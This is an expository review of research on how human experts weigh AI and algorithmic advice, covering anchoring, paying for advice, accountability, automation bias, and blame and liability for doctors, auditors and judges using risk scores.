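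Performance pay may have more effect on how much people use advice. Gino (2008), in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?*, cites two earlier studies in which people discounted advice less when their pay depended on performance. In Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, however, payment no longer predicted the weight on advice once they controlled for how experimenters had described the advisor. People may ignore advice even when prizes are very large. Overcoming Bias' *Ignoring Advice*, a blog post, quotes a study of 114 episodes of an Italian game show in which contestants could ask the audience to vote on what they should do. Their decisions had no statistically significant relation to the vote. Ignoring the audience wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the contestants were deciding how much risk to take, which is partly a matter of taste.

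### When motivation weakens an anchor

Earlier experiments had found that paying people for accuracy rarely reduces anchoring. Many psychologists concluded that people don't deliberately adjust away from a number they are given, because if they did, they would presumably adjust further when paid to be accurate. In *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) argue that this conclusion overlooks the possibility that people who try harder decide they have already adjusted too far.

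They ask the reader to imagine someone estimating the number of hairs on a buffalo after considering the figure 500,000. If she knows nothing about the subject, she might guess 520,000. Then learning that she will earn money for accuracy gives her no reason to go higher. She may worry that she should have gone down instead, and return to 510,000. If the figure had been 10 hairs, she would know that the answer was far higher, and a reward would encourage her to keep raising her estimate.

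Simmons and colleagues varied whether people knew which way to adjust from an anchor. Motivation increased the distance between the anchor and the final estimate only when people were certain of the direction. This held both for anchors the experimenters supplied and for anchors people thought of themselves.

Members of the uncertain group may still have made an effort, despite the group's result. Suppose ten auditors see an AI's estimate of $10 million for a client's bad loans, and each settles on $14 million. When they are offered a bonus, five raise their estimates to $16 million and five lower theirs to $12 million. All ten have reconsidered, but their average is still $14 million, so an experimenter who looks only at the average will conclude that the bonus had no effect.

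Enke and colleagues' anchors left people similarly uncertain about which way to adjust, because few students would know whether light takes more or less than 20 minutes to reach Jupiter. An AI's estimate usually does the same. An analyst who sees a 60% chance of a ceasefire has no reason to think it too high or too low, so a promotion that depends on her accuracy may not reduce how strongly the number anchors her. But an auditor who knows that the AI's data omit the client's worst borrower also knows that its estimate is too low, so strong motivation should move her further from it. She could overshoot, though, so moving further may not make her more accurate.

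The theory behind this is a revised version of the idea that people start from an anchor and stop adjusting too soon. Röseler and colleagues recently tested that idea with time limits and failed to confirm it, which is a reason for some caution. But if Simmons and colleagues are right, an employer could do more to reduce anchoring by telling its auditors that the AI's estimates have tended to be too low than by paying them to think harder.

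### Paying for advice

People may also use advice more because they paid for it. Gino asked 73 students for the dates of events in US history. They could see other students' answers for free on one set of 15 questions and for $4 on another set. Of the students, 95% took the free advice and 56% bought the paid advice. The average weight was 0.46 on free advice and 0.72 on paid advice.

The buyers gave free advice a weight of only about 0.4, which suggests that they were not simply people who needed more help. In a second experiment, 88 people were given both free advice and advice for which $4 was deducted from their earnings, with no choice about either. They gave the free advice a weight of 0.42 and the paid advice 0.62. In both experiments, participants knew that free and paid advice came from the same pool of answers. Gino concludes that people used paid advice more to avoid feeling that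 they had wasted their money.

Paying for advice did not clearly improve anyone's judgment. The students and their advisors were about equally knowledgeable, so the ideal weight on advice was about one half. The students gave slightly too little weight to free advice (0.46) and far too much to paid advice (0.72). If the students' and advisors' errors were unrelated, a weight of 0.72 produces a typical error about 9% larger than a weight of 0.46 does.

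These results need independent confirmation. GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports that Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 after allegations of academic misconduct, which she denies. The Many Co-Authors project covers the origins of the data in Gino's papers. Its page on this paper, *Living #136*, has no statement from her. Gino also co-wrote the 2007 study that found people take too little advice on easy questions and too much on hard ones.

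Sniezek and colleagues (2004) and Patt and colleagues (2006) also found that people used advice more when they had committed money to it beforehand. The advisors in both studies were experts, so people could reasonably have taken a high price as a sign of quality. In a hospital, the person who pays for an AI is rarely the doctor who reads its estimates. If paying affects anyone there, it is more likely to be the manager who signed the contract and has to decide whether to renew it.

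### When a mistake would hurt someone

Higher stakes can make people avoid a better source of advice. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (Filiz, Judek and colleagues, 2023) compared three situations in which a mistake could do serious harm with three in which it could not. People avoided the algorithm more often when the possible consequences were more serious. *When it really matters* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2024) tested the same idea in a laboratory experiment. People were again less willing to use an algorithm when the decision was particularly important, although they could see that it performed better than the human expert.

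Suppose an algorithm makes the right decision 70% of the time and a human expert 60%. If 30% of people choose the expert for trivial decisions and the rest choose the algorithm, 67% of those decisions will be right. If 50% choose the expert for serious decisions, 65% will be right. People would then make 200 more mistakes per 10,000 serious decisions than per 10,000 trivial ones, even though mistakes matter more in serious decisions.

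People could have a sensible reason for this. A success rate doesn't measure how bad the failures are, and an algorithm that fails less often might make worse mistakes. In the example, the expert makes 40 mistakes per 100 decisions and the algorithm makes 30, so the expert would be the better choice if the algorithm's mistakes were on average more than a third worse. People might also want someone who can explain the decision. But participants in these experiments weren't told of any such differences, so any who considered them were assuming them.

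Both experiments tested which source people chose, not how far they moved toward its estimate. In the 2023 study, only the description of the situation made it grave, and participants' choices could not injure anyone. Evidence from professionals is mixed and doesn't isolate the effect of a decision's seriousness. Call screeners in Allegheny County investigated more of the highest-risk cases once they had an algorithm, even though a child's safety depended on their decisions. Auditors in the study by Commerford and colleagues gave an AI's evidence less weight than a human specialist's, but the researchers did not compare important audits with unimportant ones. A better test would give professionals the same AI estimate for cases that differ only in how much harm a mistake would do.

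The seriousness of an error should affect what an expert does with an estimate more than it affects the estimate itself. If missing a cancer is 19 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor should order a biopsy whenever the risk is above 5%, because at 5% the two expected harms are equal (5% × 19 = 95% × 1). If missing a cancer were even worse, this threshold would be lower, but the patient would be no more likely to have cancer. Suppose a doctor thinks the risk is 3% but writes down 10% to be safe, and a colleague averages her figure with an AI's estimate of 3%. The result is 6.5%, so the patient will have a biopsy even though the doctor's real estimate and the AI's were both below the threshold.

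### Having to justify a judgment

Accountability means that someone may ask an expert to explain her judgment, and may reward or punish her for the answer. Psychologists long hoped that it would reduce bias in general. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. It is most likely to work when people learn about it before they form an opinion, and when they have to answer to an audience that

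- has views they don't know
- wants an accurate judgment
- cares more about how they reached it than about how it turned out
- is reasonably well informed
- has a legitimate reason to ask

People who know their audience's view can simply agree with it instead of thinking the question through, and those who have already committed to a judgment tend to look for reasons why they were right. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, participants read the evidence in a murder case and gave too much weight to whatever came first. Telling them before they read the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict removed this effect, but telling them afterwards did not.

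An expert who will have to explain her estimate should therefore be told so before she sees the AI's. If a hospital asks for her reasons only after something has gone wrong, she will probably defend what she did.

Some of the conditions are hard to meet at work. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that people usually know their audience, such as a manager or the voters. An auditor often knows which figure the client would like, and may also guess what her superiors think of AI. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that when managers decide what to report, they anticipate how the people they answer to will value an algorithm's advice. If so, what looks like a manager's own judgment of the algorithm partly reflects how she expects others to judge it.

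Lerner and Tetlock also warn that more thought can make a judgment worse. Tetlock and Boettger found in 1989 that people held accountable for their judgments gave more weight to irrelevant details as well as relevant ones. An analyst who expects to defend her ceasefire forecast may read an AI's reasoning carefully and be influenced by the parts that have no bearing on the forecast.

### Accountability and automated errors

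Accountability has made people less likely to miss an automated system's mistakes, at least in the laboratory. The best-known experiments used a simulated flight. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a version in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to watch a map and a set of gauges, and press a button when the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended what to do.

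The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and other instruments were always right, so they could catch every mistake by looking at another part of the screen.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, out of the 6 the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
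| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the students' overall performance, but they followed most of its wrong instructions. Excessive faith in the aid can't fully explain this, because they estimated that it announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. If they had kept the benefits of the aid and caught all 12 of its errors, they would have responded correctly to about 95 events.

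Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested whether accountability would reduce errors in such a task. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Those held accountable for how fast they responded or how well they kept the symbol on its target did not show this benefit.

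The difference makes sense, because people have limited attention and direct it to whatever someone will ask about. A student who expects questions about her joystick will watch the target and have less time for the gauges. Similarly, if a hospital holds radiologists accountable for the number of scans they read, they could become less likely to notice an AI's mistakes, even though they would all feel accountable.

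Two later experiments with automated aids also found effects of accountability. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid misidentified more targets, except among those held accountable. Wilkins had 40 participants play a computer game with an automated partner, telling half that an interview would follow and the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how much they shared with the partner and in their scores. However, the second group had been given a reason to make less effort, so the comparison may exaggerate the effect an interview would have in a normal workplace.

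In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often against other instruments and made fewer errors.

One explanation is that pilots already feel responsible for their passengers, so an experimenter's request for an explanation adds little to that feeling. If so, a new reporting rule might also do little to make experienced staff more careful. The link between feeling accountable and checking is also open to interpretation, because the researchers looked for it only afterwards. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case making pilots feel more accountable might not lead them to check more.

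### Judging the process or the outcome

Process accountability means having to justify how one reached a judgment, and outcome accountability means being evaluated on how it turned out. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour process accountability. Someone who fears a bad outcome may become defensive or stick to an earlier decision, and the outcome also depends on luck, which she can't control.

A large forecasting experiment complicated this advice. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance Under Uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to process accountability, outcome accountability, both or neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Those accountable for outcomes were more accurate than those accountable for process, and this gap grew over time, but those accountable for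 process shared knowledge that was more useful to other people. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process-only group and shared knowledge better than the outcome-only group.

Outcome accountability probably worked in the tournament because the forecasters answered many questions and learned the results. Luck matters much more when there are few questions. Suppose every event in a series has a 70% chance of happening, and a good forecaster always says 70% while a poor one always says 50%. The poor forecaster will have the better Brier score 30% of the time after one event, 15% of the time after ten and 5% of the time after fifty. A supervisor who judges an analyst by whether one ceasefire held will therefore often reward the wrong person, while a tournament organiser rarely will.

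Under outcome accountability, a forecaster whose AI is more accurate than she is can get a good score by copying it, but her employer then learns nothing from her. The employer could instead reward her for the amount by which she beats the AI's score, so that copying would earn her nothing. She would still do best on average by reporting what she believes, because her answer doesn't affect the AI's score. For example, if the AI puts the probability of a ceasefire at 60%, she says 45% and it doesn't happen, the AI's Brier score is 0.36 and hers is about 0.20. Lower scores are better, so she gains 0.16.

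Process accountability has to cover decisions to follow the AI as well as decisions to overrule it. The screeners in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the tool's mandatory label, but not to follow it. A rule like this doesn't make people justify the mistakes they make by following the AI, and it makes following the AI the safer choice for anyone worried about blame. An audit firm could instead ask for reasons in a random sample of all cases, whether or not the auditor followed the AI. Auditors would have to record their own estimates and reasons before seeing the AI's figure, or reviewers could not tell whether they had assessed that figure or merely repeated it.

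### Do higher stakes make experts more careful?

In Dell'Acqua's model, an expert checks an AI's output only when the risk of a mistake outweighs the effort. If checking sometimes fails to reveal the error, she will check when

chance that the AI is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the mistake to her > cost of checking

The table gives the error rate above which it is worth her while.

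| Cost of a mistake, compared with the cost of checking | Checking always reveals the error | Checking reveals one error in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 10% | never |
| 100 times | 1% | 10% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 1% |

Higher stakes make an operator check an AI's estimates more often, but they don't necessarily make her better at finding errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in 2% of cases. If a glance at the gauges always exposes its errors, she will check once avoiding an error is worth the effort of 50 glances to her. If a glance exposes only one error in ten, avoiding an error has to be worth the effort of 500 glances, and she will still miss nine errors in ten when she does check.

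An expert deciding how far to rely on an AI estimate weighs what a mistake would mean for her. Harm to a patient affects a doctor's decision only as far as she cares about it or expects someone to trace it back to her. Most doctors do care, but the AI's mistakes may not come to light for years, and an analyst may never learn that she relied on one. An expert can therefore have little to lose from getting a single estimate wrong, even when her work greatly affects other people.

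A radiologist may also be unable to try harder. The students in Enke and colleagues' experiment had up to 100 minutes for work that took about an hour, so those offered a large bonus could take longer. A radiologist with 60 scans to read before the evening can spend more time on one only by spending less on the others. When every scan is important, she can't use importance to decide which one to check.

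Experts may well use AI estimates better than students do, but their knowledge is a better reason to expect this than the stakes they face. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues gave trainee radiologists invented cases, so no trainee's answer could harm a real patient. The senior trainees still resisted wrong AI estimates much better than the junior ones.

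## Following AI advice to share the blame

An expert may follow advice so that she isn't the only one to blame if things go wrong. Harvey and Fischer found signs of this in an experiment reported in *Taking Advice*. People with experience of the task took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Higher stakes don't make advice more accurate, and Harvey and Fischer concluded that people wanted to share responsibility when an error was risky. But the extra weight could also have been an attempt to be accurate, since people who normally give advice too little weight may correct this when they try harder.

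Sharing responsibility is one form of defensive decision-making, in which someone picks the option that is easiest to justify over the one she thinks best. A manager may hire a famous consultancy because nobody will criticise the choice, and a doctor may order a scan she thinks unnecessary because patients rarely sue over an extra one. Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk of a stroke at 2% and an AI puts it at 12%. If she writes down 10%, her weight on advice is 0.8. She may have found the AI's estimate convincing, or she may have worried about having to justify ignoring it in a lawsuit.

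The argument that this motive causes overreliance has four steps:

1. Experts expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed the AI than if they overruled it.
2. Other people do blame them less.
3. Experts give the AI's estimates more weight partly for this reason.
4. The extra weight is more than the AI's accuracy justifies.

Researchers have often tested how observers assign blame. They have rarely tested whether the prospect of blame changes an expert's estimate.

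### What doctors expect

Many doctors expect to take the blame whether they follow an AI or disagree with it. In interviews reported in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one said that if a psychiatrist trusted a machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Others worried about their legal position if they disagreed with an AI. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for an AI's bad outcomes, and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

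These answers don't contradict the argument. A psychiatrist who expects blame for following a faulty AI may expect even more for overruling a correct one. Only the difference in blame gives her a reason to follow the AI, and the surveys did not measure that difference.

Radiologists are usually legally responsible for their readings whether or not they rely on AI, according to *Artificial intelligence in musculoskeletal radiology*. *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* reports that doctors have responded to the lack of clear legislation by using AI mainly to confirm their own work. This gives a doctor some support when the AI's result matches hers, but when it differs, she has to decide how to respond to a warning she requested.

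### Mock jurors and doctors who overrule an AI

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested how potential jurors would judge a doctor who accepted or rejected AI advice. About 1,350 US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about a drug dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher rating means a lower risk of liability.

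Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with members of the public in the US and Germany and with German doctors (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). They included doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings from both studies by the dose the patient received.

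| Dose given | AI's recommendation | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Other dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Other dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In every group, participants rated each dose as more reasonable if the AI had recommended it. In 2020, the AI's recommendation raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points. In the later US sample, it raised ratings by only 0.42 points, but the two samples came from different recruitment companies, so attitudes may not have changed that much. Among German doctors, the recommendation made a clear difference only for the unusual dose, raising its rating by 0.76 points.

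A doctor who rejects an AI's standard recommendation therefore loses the protection of both the AI and ordinary practice, while one who rejects an unusual recommendation loses only the AI's. Tacconelli and colleagues found that accepting and rejecting unusual advice looked about equally reasonable in all three samples. So the fear of blame gives doctors a strong reason to follow an AI when it recommends the usual treatment, and little reason either way when it doesn't.

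These experiments had no group in which the doctor worked without AI, so they can't show whether following an AI reduces blame or overruling one increases it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues that did. More than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. In one case, a patient's brain scan showed bleeding:

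| Situation | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found the bleeding | nearly 75% |

Without information about error rates, agreeing with the AI only slightly reduced the radiologist's blame for a mistake, while disagreeing with it increased her blame a lot. "Sharing the blame" is therefore a slightly misleading description of her position.

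When jurors penalized the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI, they may have been partly making a sensible inference about how hard the case was, rather than just deferring to the AI. If the AI found the bleeding, there was presumably something to see on the scan, and a careful radiologist might have seen it. If the AI missed it too, the signs may have been faint. The penalty becomes unfair if jurors forget that the AI also raises false alarms and that the radiologist had to judge the scan without knowing the outcome.

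Real trials could go differently, because jurors discuss the case and hear experts from both sides. Tacconelli and colleagues say that there have been too few negligence cases involving medical AI to study how courts decide them. Most malpractice cases settle. A settlement depends partly on what each side thinks a jury would decide, so potential jurors' opinions can affect a doctor who never goes to court.

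### Does a machine take the blame better than a colleague?

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested this with real money. At a German university, 149 participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether to let their own answers determine another participant's pay or to delegate the task. Half could delegate to another person and half to an algorithm the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the people did. The person affected could then raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4.

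When the outcome was bad, people still gave small rewards on average. In the algorithm group, choosers received €1.30 if they had delegated to the algorithm and €0.85 if they had relied on their own work (p = 0.041). In the other group, choosers received €0.83 if they had delegated to a person and €0.73 if they had relied on their own work, a difference that could be due to chance.

This is weak evidence that delegating to a machine protects people from blame better than delegating to a person. Delegating was worth 44 cents with the algorithm and 10 cents with a person, but Feier and colleagues did not report a test of whether those gains differ. Participants also did not clearly take advantage of any difference. Of those who could delegate to the algorithm, 56% did, compared with 46% for the human agent, and that gap could also be due to chance. Participants mostly delegated when they thought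 they had done badly on the puzzles, which was a good reason to delegate.

The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* reports experiments in which people cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine. Over 80% cheated when they could give the machine a general goal instead of explicit instructions. The cheating may have had more to do with participants' own consciences than with what others would think of them, and a doctor who follows an AI's estimate, unlike them, isn't trying to cheat anyone.

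An expert who takes advice stays more involved in the decision than one who delegates it. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025), people punished a selfish decision less if an advisor had recommended it than if the decision-maker had received no advice. The punishment was about the same whether the advisor was a person or an AI, but people considered the decision-maker slightly more responsible after AI advice than after human advice. The score for how much responsibility had shifted to the advisor was 37.8 for a human and 35.7 for an AI.

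### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studied automation in aviation, used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the person nearest to the machine similarly protects the system and the company behind it. An expert in this position would have more to fear from following an AI than from following a colleague, because only the colleague can be held to account.

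Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, found something similar in four studies with 1,801 participants. People read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, but weren't told which member had caused it. Participants who imagined themselves on the team rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 if their partner was an AI and 41 if it was a person. The gap was about 10 points in two later studies, and between 9 and 14 points when participants judged someone else on the team.

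Nyilasy and colleagues found that people held someone who worked with an AI more responsible for a mistake than someone who worked with another person, because they saw the AI as less autonomous. The participants only imagined the mistake, though, and nobody faced a penalty. The study also didn't compare working with an AI to working alone. Someone who decides alone would presumably bear nearly all the responsibility, so working with an AI may still reduce a person's share, though by less than working with a colleague would.

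Observers sometimes blame the AI itself. In a 50-person study in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged an AI more severely than its user and thought the AI could have foreseen the outcome better. This helps the user only if the blame stays with the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested what happens when it can't. They asked 199 Americans to divide the fault for an accident involving generative AI between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. They then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked the participants to divide the fault again.

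In the first round, 36% of participants assigned some of the fault to the AI. When they had to reassign that share, they often moved some of it to the user or the victim instead of moving it all to the company. Nguyen and colleagues estimate that this happened in 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it. The scenarios included a fake kidnapping and a loss of data, but not a professional's estimate. Still, the same thing could happen to a doctor if a jury blamed the AI, and she might have to pay for its share.

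### Judges who receive risk scores

American judges provide evidence that laboratory studies can't about whether experts respond to blame at work. Many judges face elections, and their mistakes can become public. Everyone can see the mistake if a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, but nobody finds out if she jails someone who would have done no harm.

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges could already learn whether a simple algorithm rated a defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money for release if the risk was low or moderate. The algorithm's calculations did not change. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

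Albright compares two explanations. If judges use an algorithm only to learn about risk, the recommendation should have had no effect, because it contained no new information. If it protects them from blame, they should have become more lenient wherever it applied. A simple model of a judge who wants to avoid criticism shows why. Suppose she faces an average penalty of 10 units for requiring money bail and 50 for releasing someone who then reoffends. She will release anyone whose risk of reoffending is below 20% (10/50). If being able to point to a recommendation reduces the 50 to 40, she will release anyone below 25%, even though her estimate of each person's risk is the same.

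After the law took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, but it hardly changed for high-risk defendants. Some of the rise might have come from judges learning defendants' risk levels, because the law also required them to consider the risk level, which they had apparently done in only about 80% of cases before. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common for defendants near the border between moderate and high risk. Leniency also rose by about 15 points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, even though judges didn't need an algorithm to know that these defendants were low-risk.

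So learning about defendants can't explain most of the change. Cover can, but so can other motives. The recommendation came from the state legislature, and judges may have followed it because they felt bound to carry out the legislature's wishes. Some may have wanted to avoid giving even a short reason for departing from it. In another version of the abstract, Albright says only that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions", which would include the effort of giving a reason. Albright's direct evidence of cover is anecdotal, such as judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. A stronger test would be whether recommendations have more effect on judges who are about to face an election.

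*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied risk scores that Virginia courts began using in sentencing in the early 2000s. For nonviolent crimes, a low enough score brought a recommendation to keep the offender out of prison and jail. Offenders who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations, and they seem to have used the scores less over time.

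Judges in Virginia may have used a risk-scoring tool for sex offenders as cover for leniency. The state designed the tool to allow longer sentences for high-risk offenders and made no provision for shorter ones, but sentences fell overall after the state introduced it. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac in interviews that they suffered more for wrongly releasing someone than for wrongly locking someone up. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score protected judges who wanted to be lenient from political blame. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a convicted murderer whose crimes while on leave from prison featured in attack ads in the 1988 presidential campaign. Judges might instead have learned from the tool that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought, but this seems unlikely because the tool only ranked offenders and gave no probabilities.

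The wish to avoid blame explains the results for nonviolent offenders less neatly. The overall rate of imprisonment did not change, because judges became more lenient with people who scored low but harsher with people who scored high. Avoiding blame could account for this too, since a high score makes leniency harder to defend. It doesn't easily explain why judges came to use the scores less over time, since a score should protect a judge as well in the fifth year of use as in the first. Judges were also often lenient with young offenders despite their high scores, probably because they considered young people less culpable.

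Judges varied widely in both states, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). In Kentucky, some released over 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others released almost none. In Virginia, the strictest judges kept about 20% of low-risk offenders out of prison, and the most lenient kept out nearly 70%. All of them could have used the same recommendation to share the blame, so many evidently had stronger reasons to ignore it.

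Some judges may also use a score to defend a decision they have already made. Esthappan (2025, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*) interviewed judges in four large US courts and found that they used risk scores strategically to deal with competing pressures. A judge who mentions a score only when it supports her is using it to defend her decision, but it hasn't changed what she decided. Following a score for protection can also be mistaken for trusting it, because the judge can easily say that she found it informative.

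### When the wish for cover makes estimates worse

Whether the wish for cover leads to too much reliance depends on how good the AI is. Suppose an auditor dislikes being wrong, and also dislikes being far from the AI's estimate in case someone later asks why. Let k be how much she minds the squared distance from the AI's estimate, compared with the squared error in her own final estimate. If w is the weight that would make her estimate most accurate, the weight she will choose is

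(w + k) / (1 + k)

If k is 0, she cares only about accuracy and chooses w. As k grows, she moves closer to copying the AI. The table shows the result for an auditor whose typical error is $10 million and who minds both equally (k = 1), assuming her errors and the AI's are unrelated.

| AI's typical error | Most accurate weight | Weight she chooses | Lowest possible error | Her actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
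| $5 million | 0.80 | 0.90 | $4.5 million | $4.6 million |
| $10 million | 0.50 | 0.75 | $7.1 million | $7.9 million |
| $20 million | 0.20 | 0.60 | $8.9 million | $12.6 million |

An expert's wish to share the blame does almost no harm when she uses the best AI, but with the worst AI it makes her less accurate than she would be alone.

The table assumes that she would otherwise choose the right weight, but most people give advice too little weight. If she would have given the AI with a typical error of $5 million a weight of only 0.3, her wish to share the blame raises this to 0.65, and her own typical error falls from $7.2 million to $4.8 million. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random.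 Fear of blame might also have improved these judges' decisions if it had made them override the algorithm less often.

A judge who follows a recommendation as protection against blame adopts someone else's view of how much risk is acceptable, along with a prediction. In Kentucky, about 90% of defendants qualified for the lenient recommendation, whereas judges had previously been lenient with 32%. The state could have set a much lower threshold using the same risk scores, and judges who followed the recommendation would then have been harsher.

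The pressure can also work in only one direction. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who missed something the AI had found lost the support of almost 20% more jurors than those who had no AI, but radiologists who agreed with a mistaken all-clear gained the support of only 6% more. A doctor may therefore raise her estimate of a patient's risk from 2% to 10% when the AI's estimate is 12%, but keep her estimate at 12% when the AI's is 2%. Her average weight on advice across the two cases is 0.4, which looks like ordinary caution, but her estimates are systematically too high. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this leads to needless tests and anxiety for patients.

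### Who answers for an override

Rules can change how much an expert relies on an AI without changing the AI or what she knows about it. Suppose she has to follow or overrule a yes-or-no recommendation, and wrongly doing either would be equally harmful. For the sake of accuracy, she should overrule it whenever she thinks it is more likely to be wrong than right. If she wants to minimise blame, she will overrule it only when

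chance that the AI is wrong > blame for wrongly overruling / (blame for wrongly overruling + blame for wrongly following)

| Blame for wrongly overruling the AI, compared with wrongly following it | How likely the AI must be to be wrong before she overrules it |
|---|---|
| One third as much | 25% |
| The same | 50% |
| Three times as much | 75% |
| Nine times as much | 90% |

An employer that asks for reasons only when someone overrules the AI encourages its staff to follow the AI to protect themselves from blame. So does a hospital that promises to defend any doctor who followed the software. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) points out that liability also influences the hospitals that adopt such tools and the companies that make them. A hospital that expects to lose lawsuits over ignored warnings has a reason to discourage overrides, even if its doctors are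 usually right to ignore the warnings.

An expert who is held liable for the AI's mistakes may reject good advice, or avoid consulting the AI where she has the choice. Lawmakers can limit this by assigning fault to the companies involved. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between an automated tool's developer and the organisation that deployed it, in discrimination cases where the tool materially influenced an important decision. They propose that anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care should be liable for the victim's whole compensation, even if others were also at fault. That would protect victims, but a careless professional could owe the full amount for a mistake that was mostly the AI's.

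A hospital can also make it safer for doctors to disagree with an AI by having them read each scan both before and after seeing its result, though this takes more time. Penn State describes a later experiment in which Bernstein and colleagues gave 282 mock jurors a case where an AI correctly flagged bleeding on a brain scan but the radiologist saw none. Nearly 75% of jurors found that she had failed in her duty to the patient when she had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when she had also read it beforehand.
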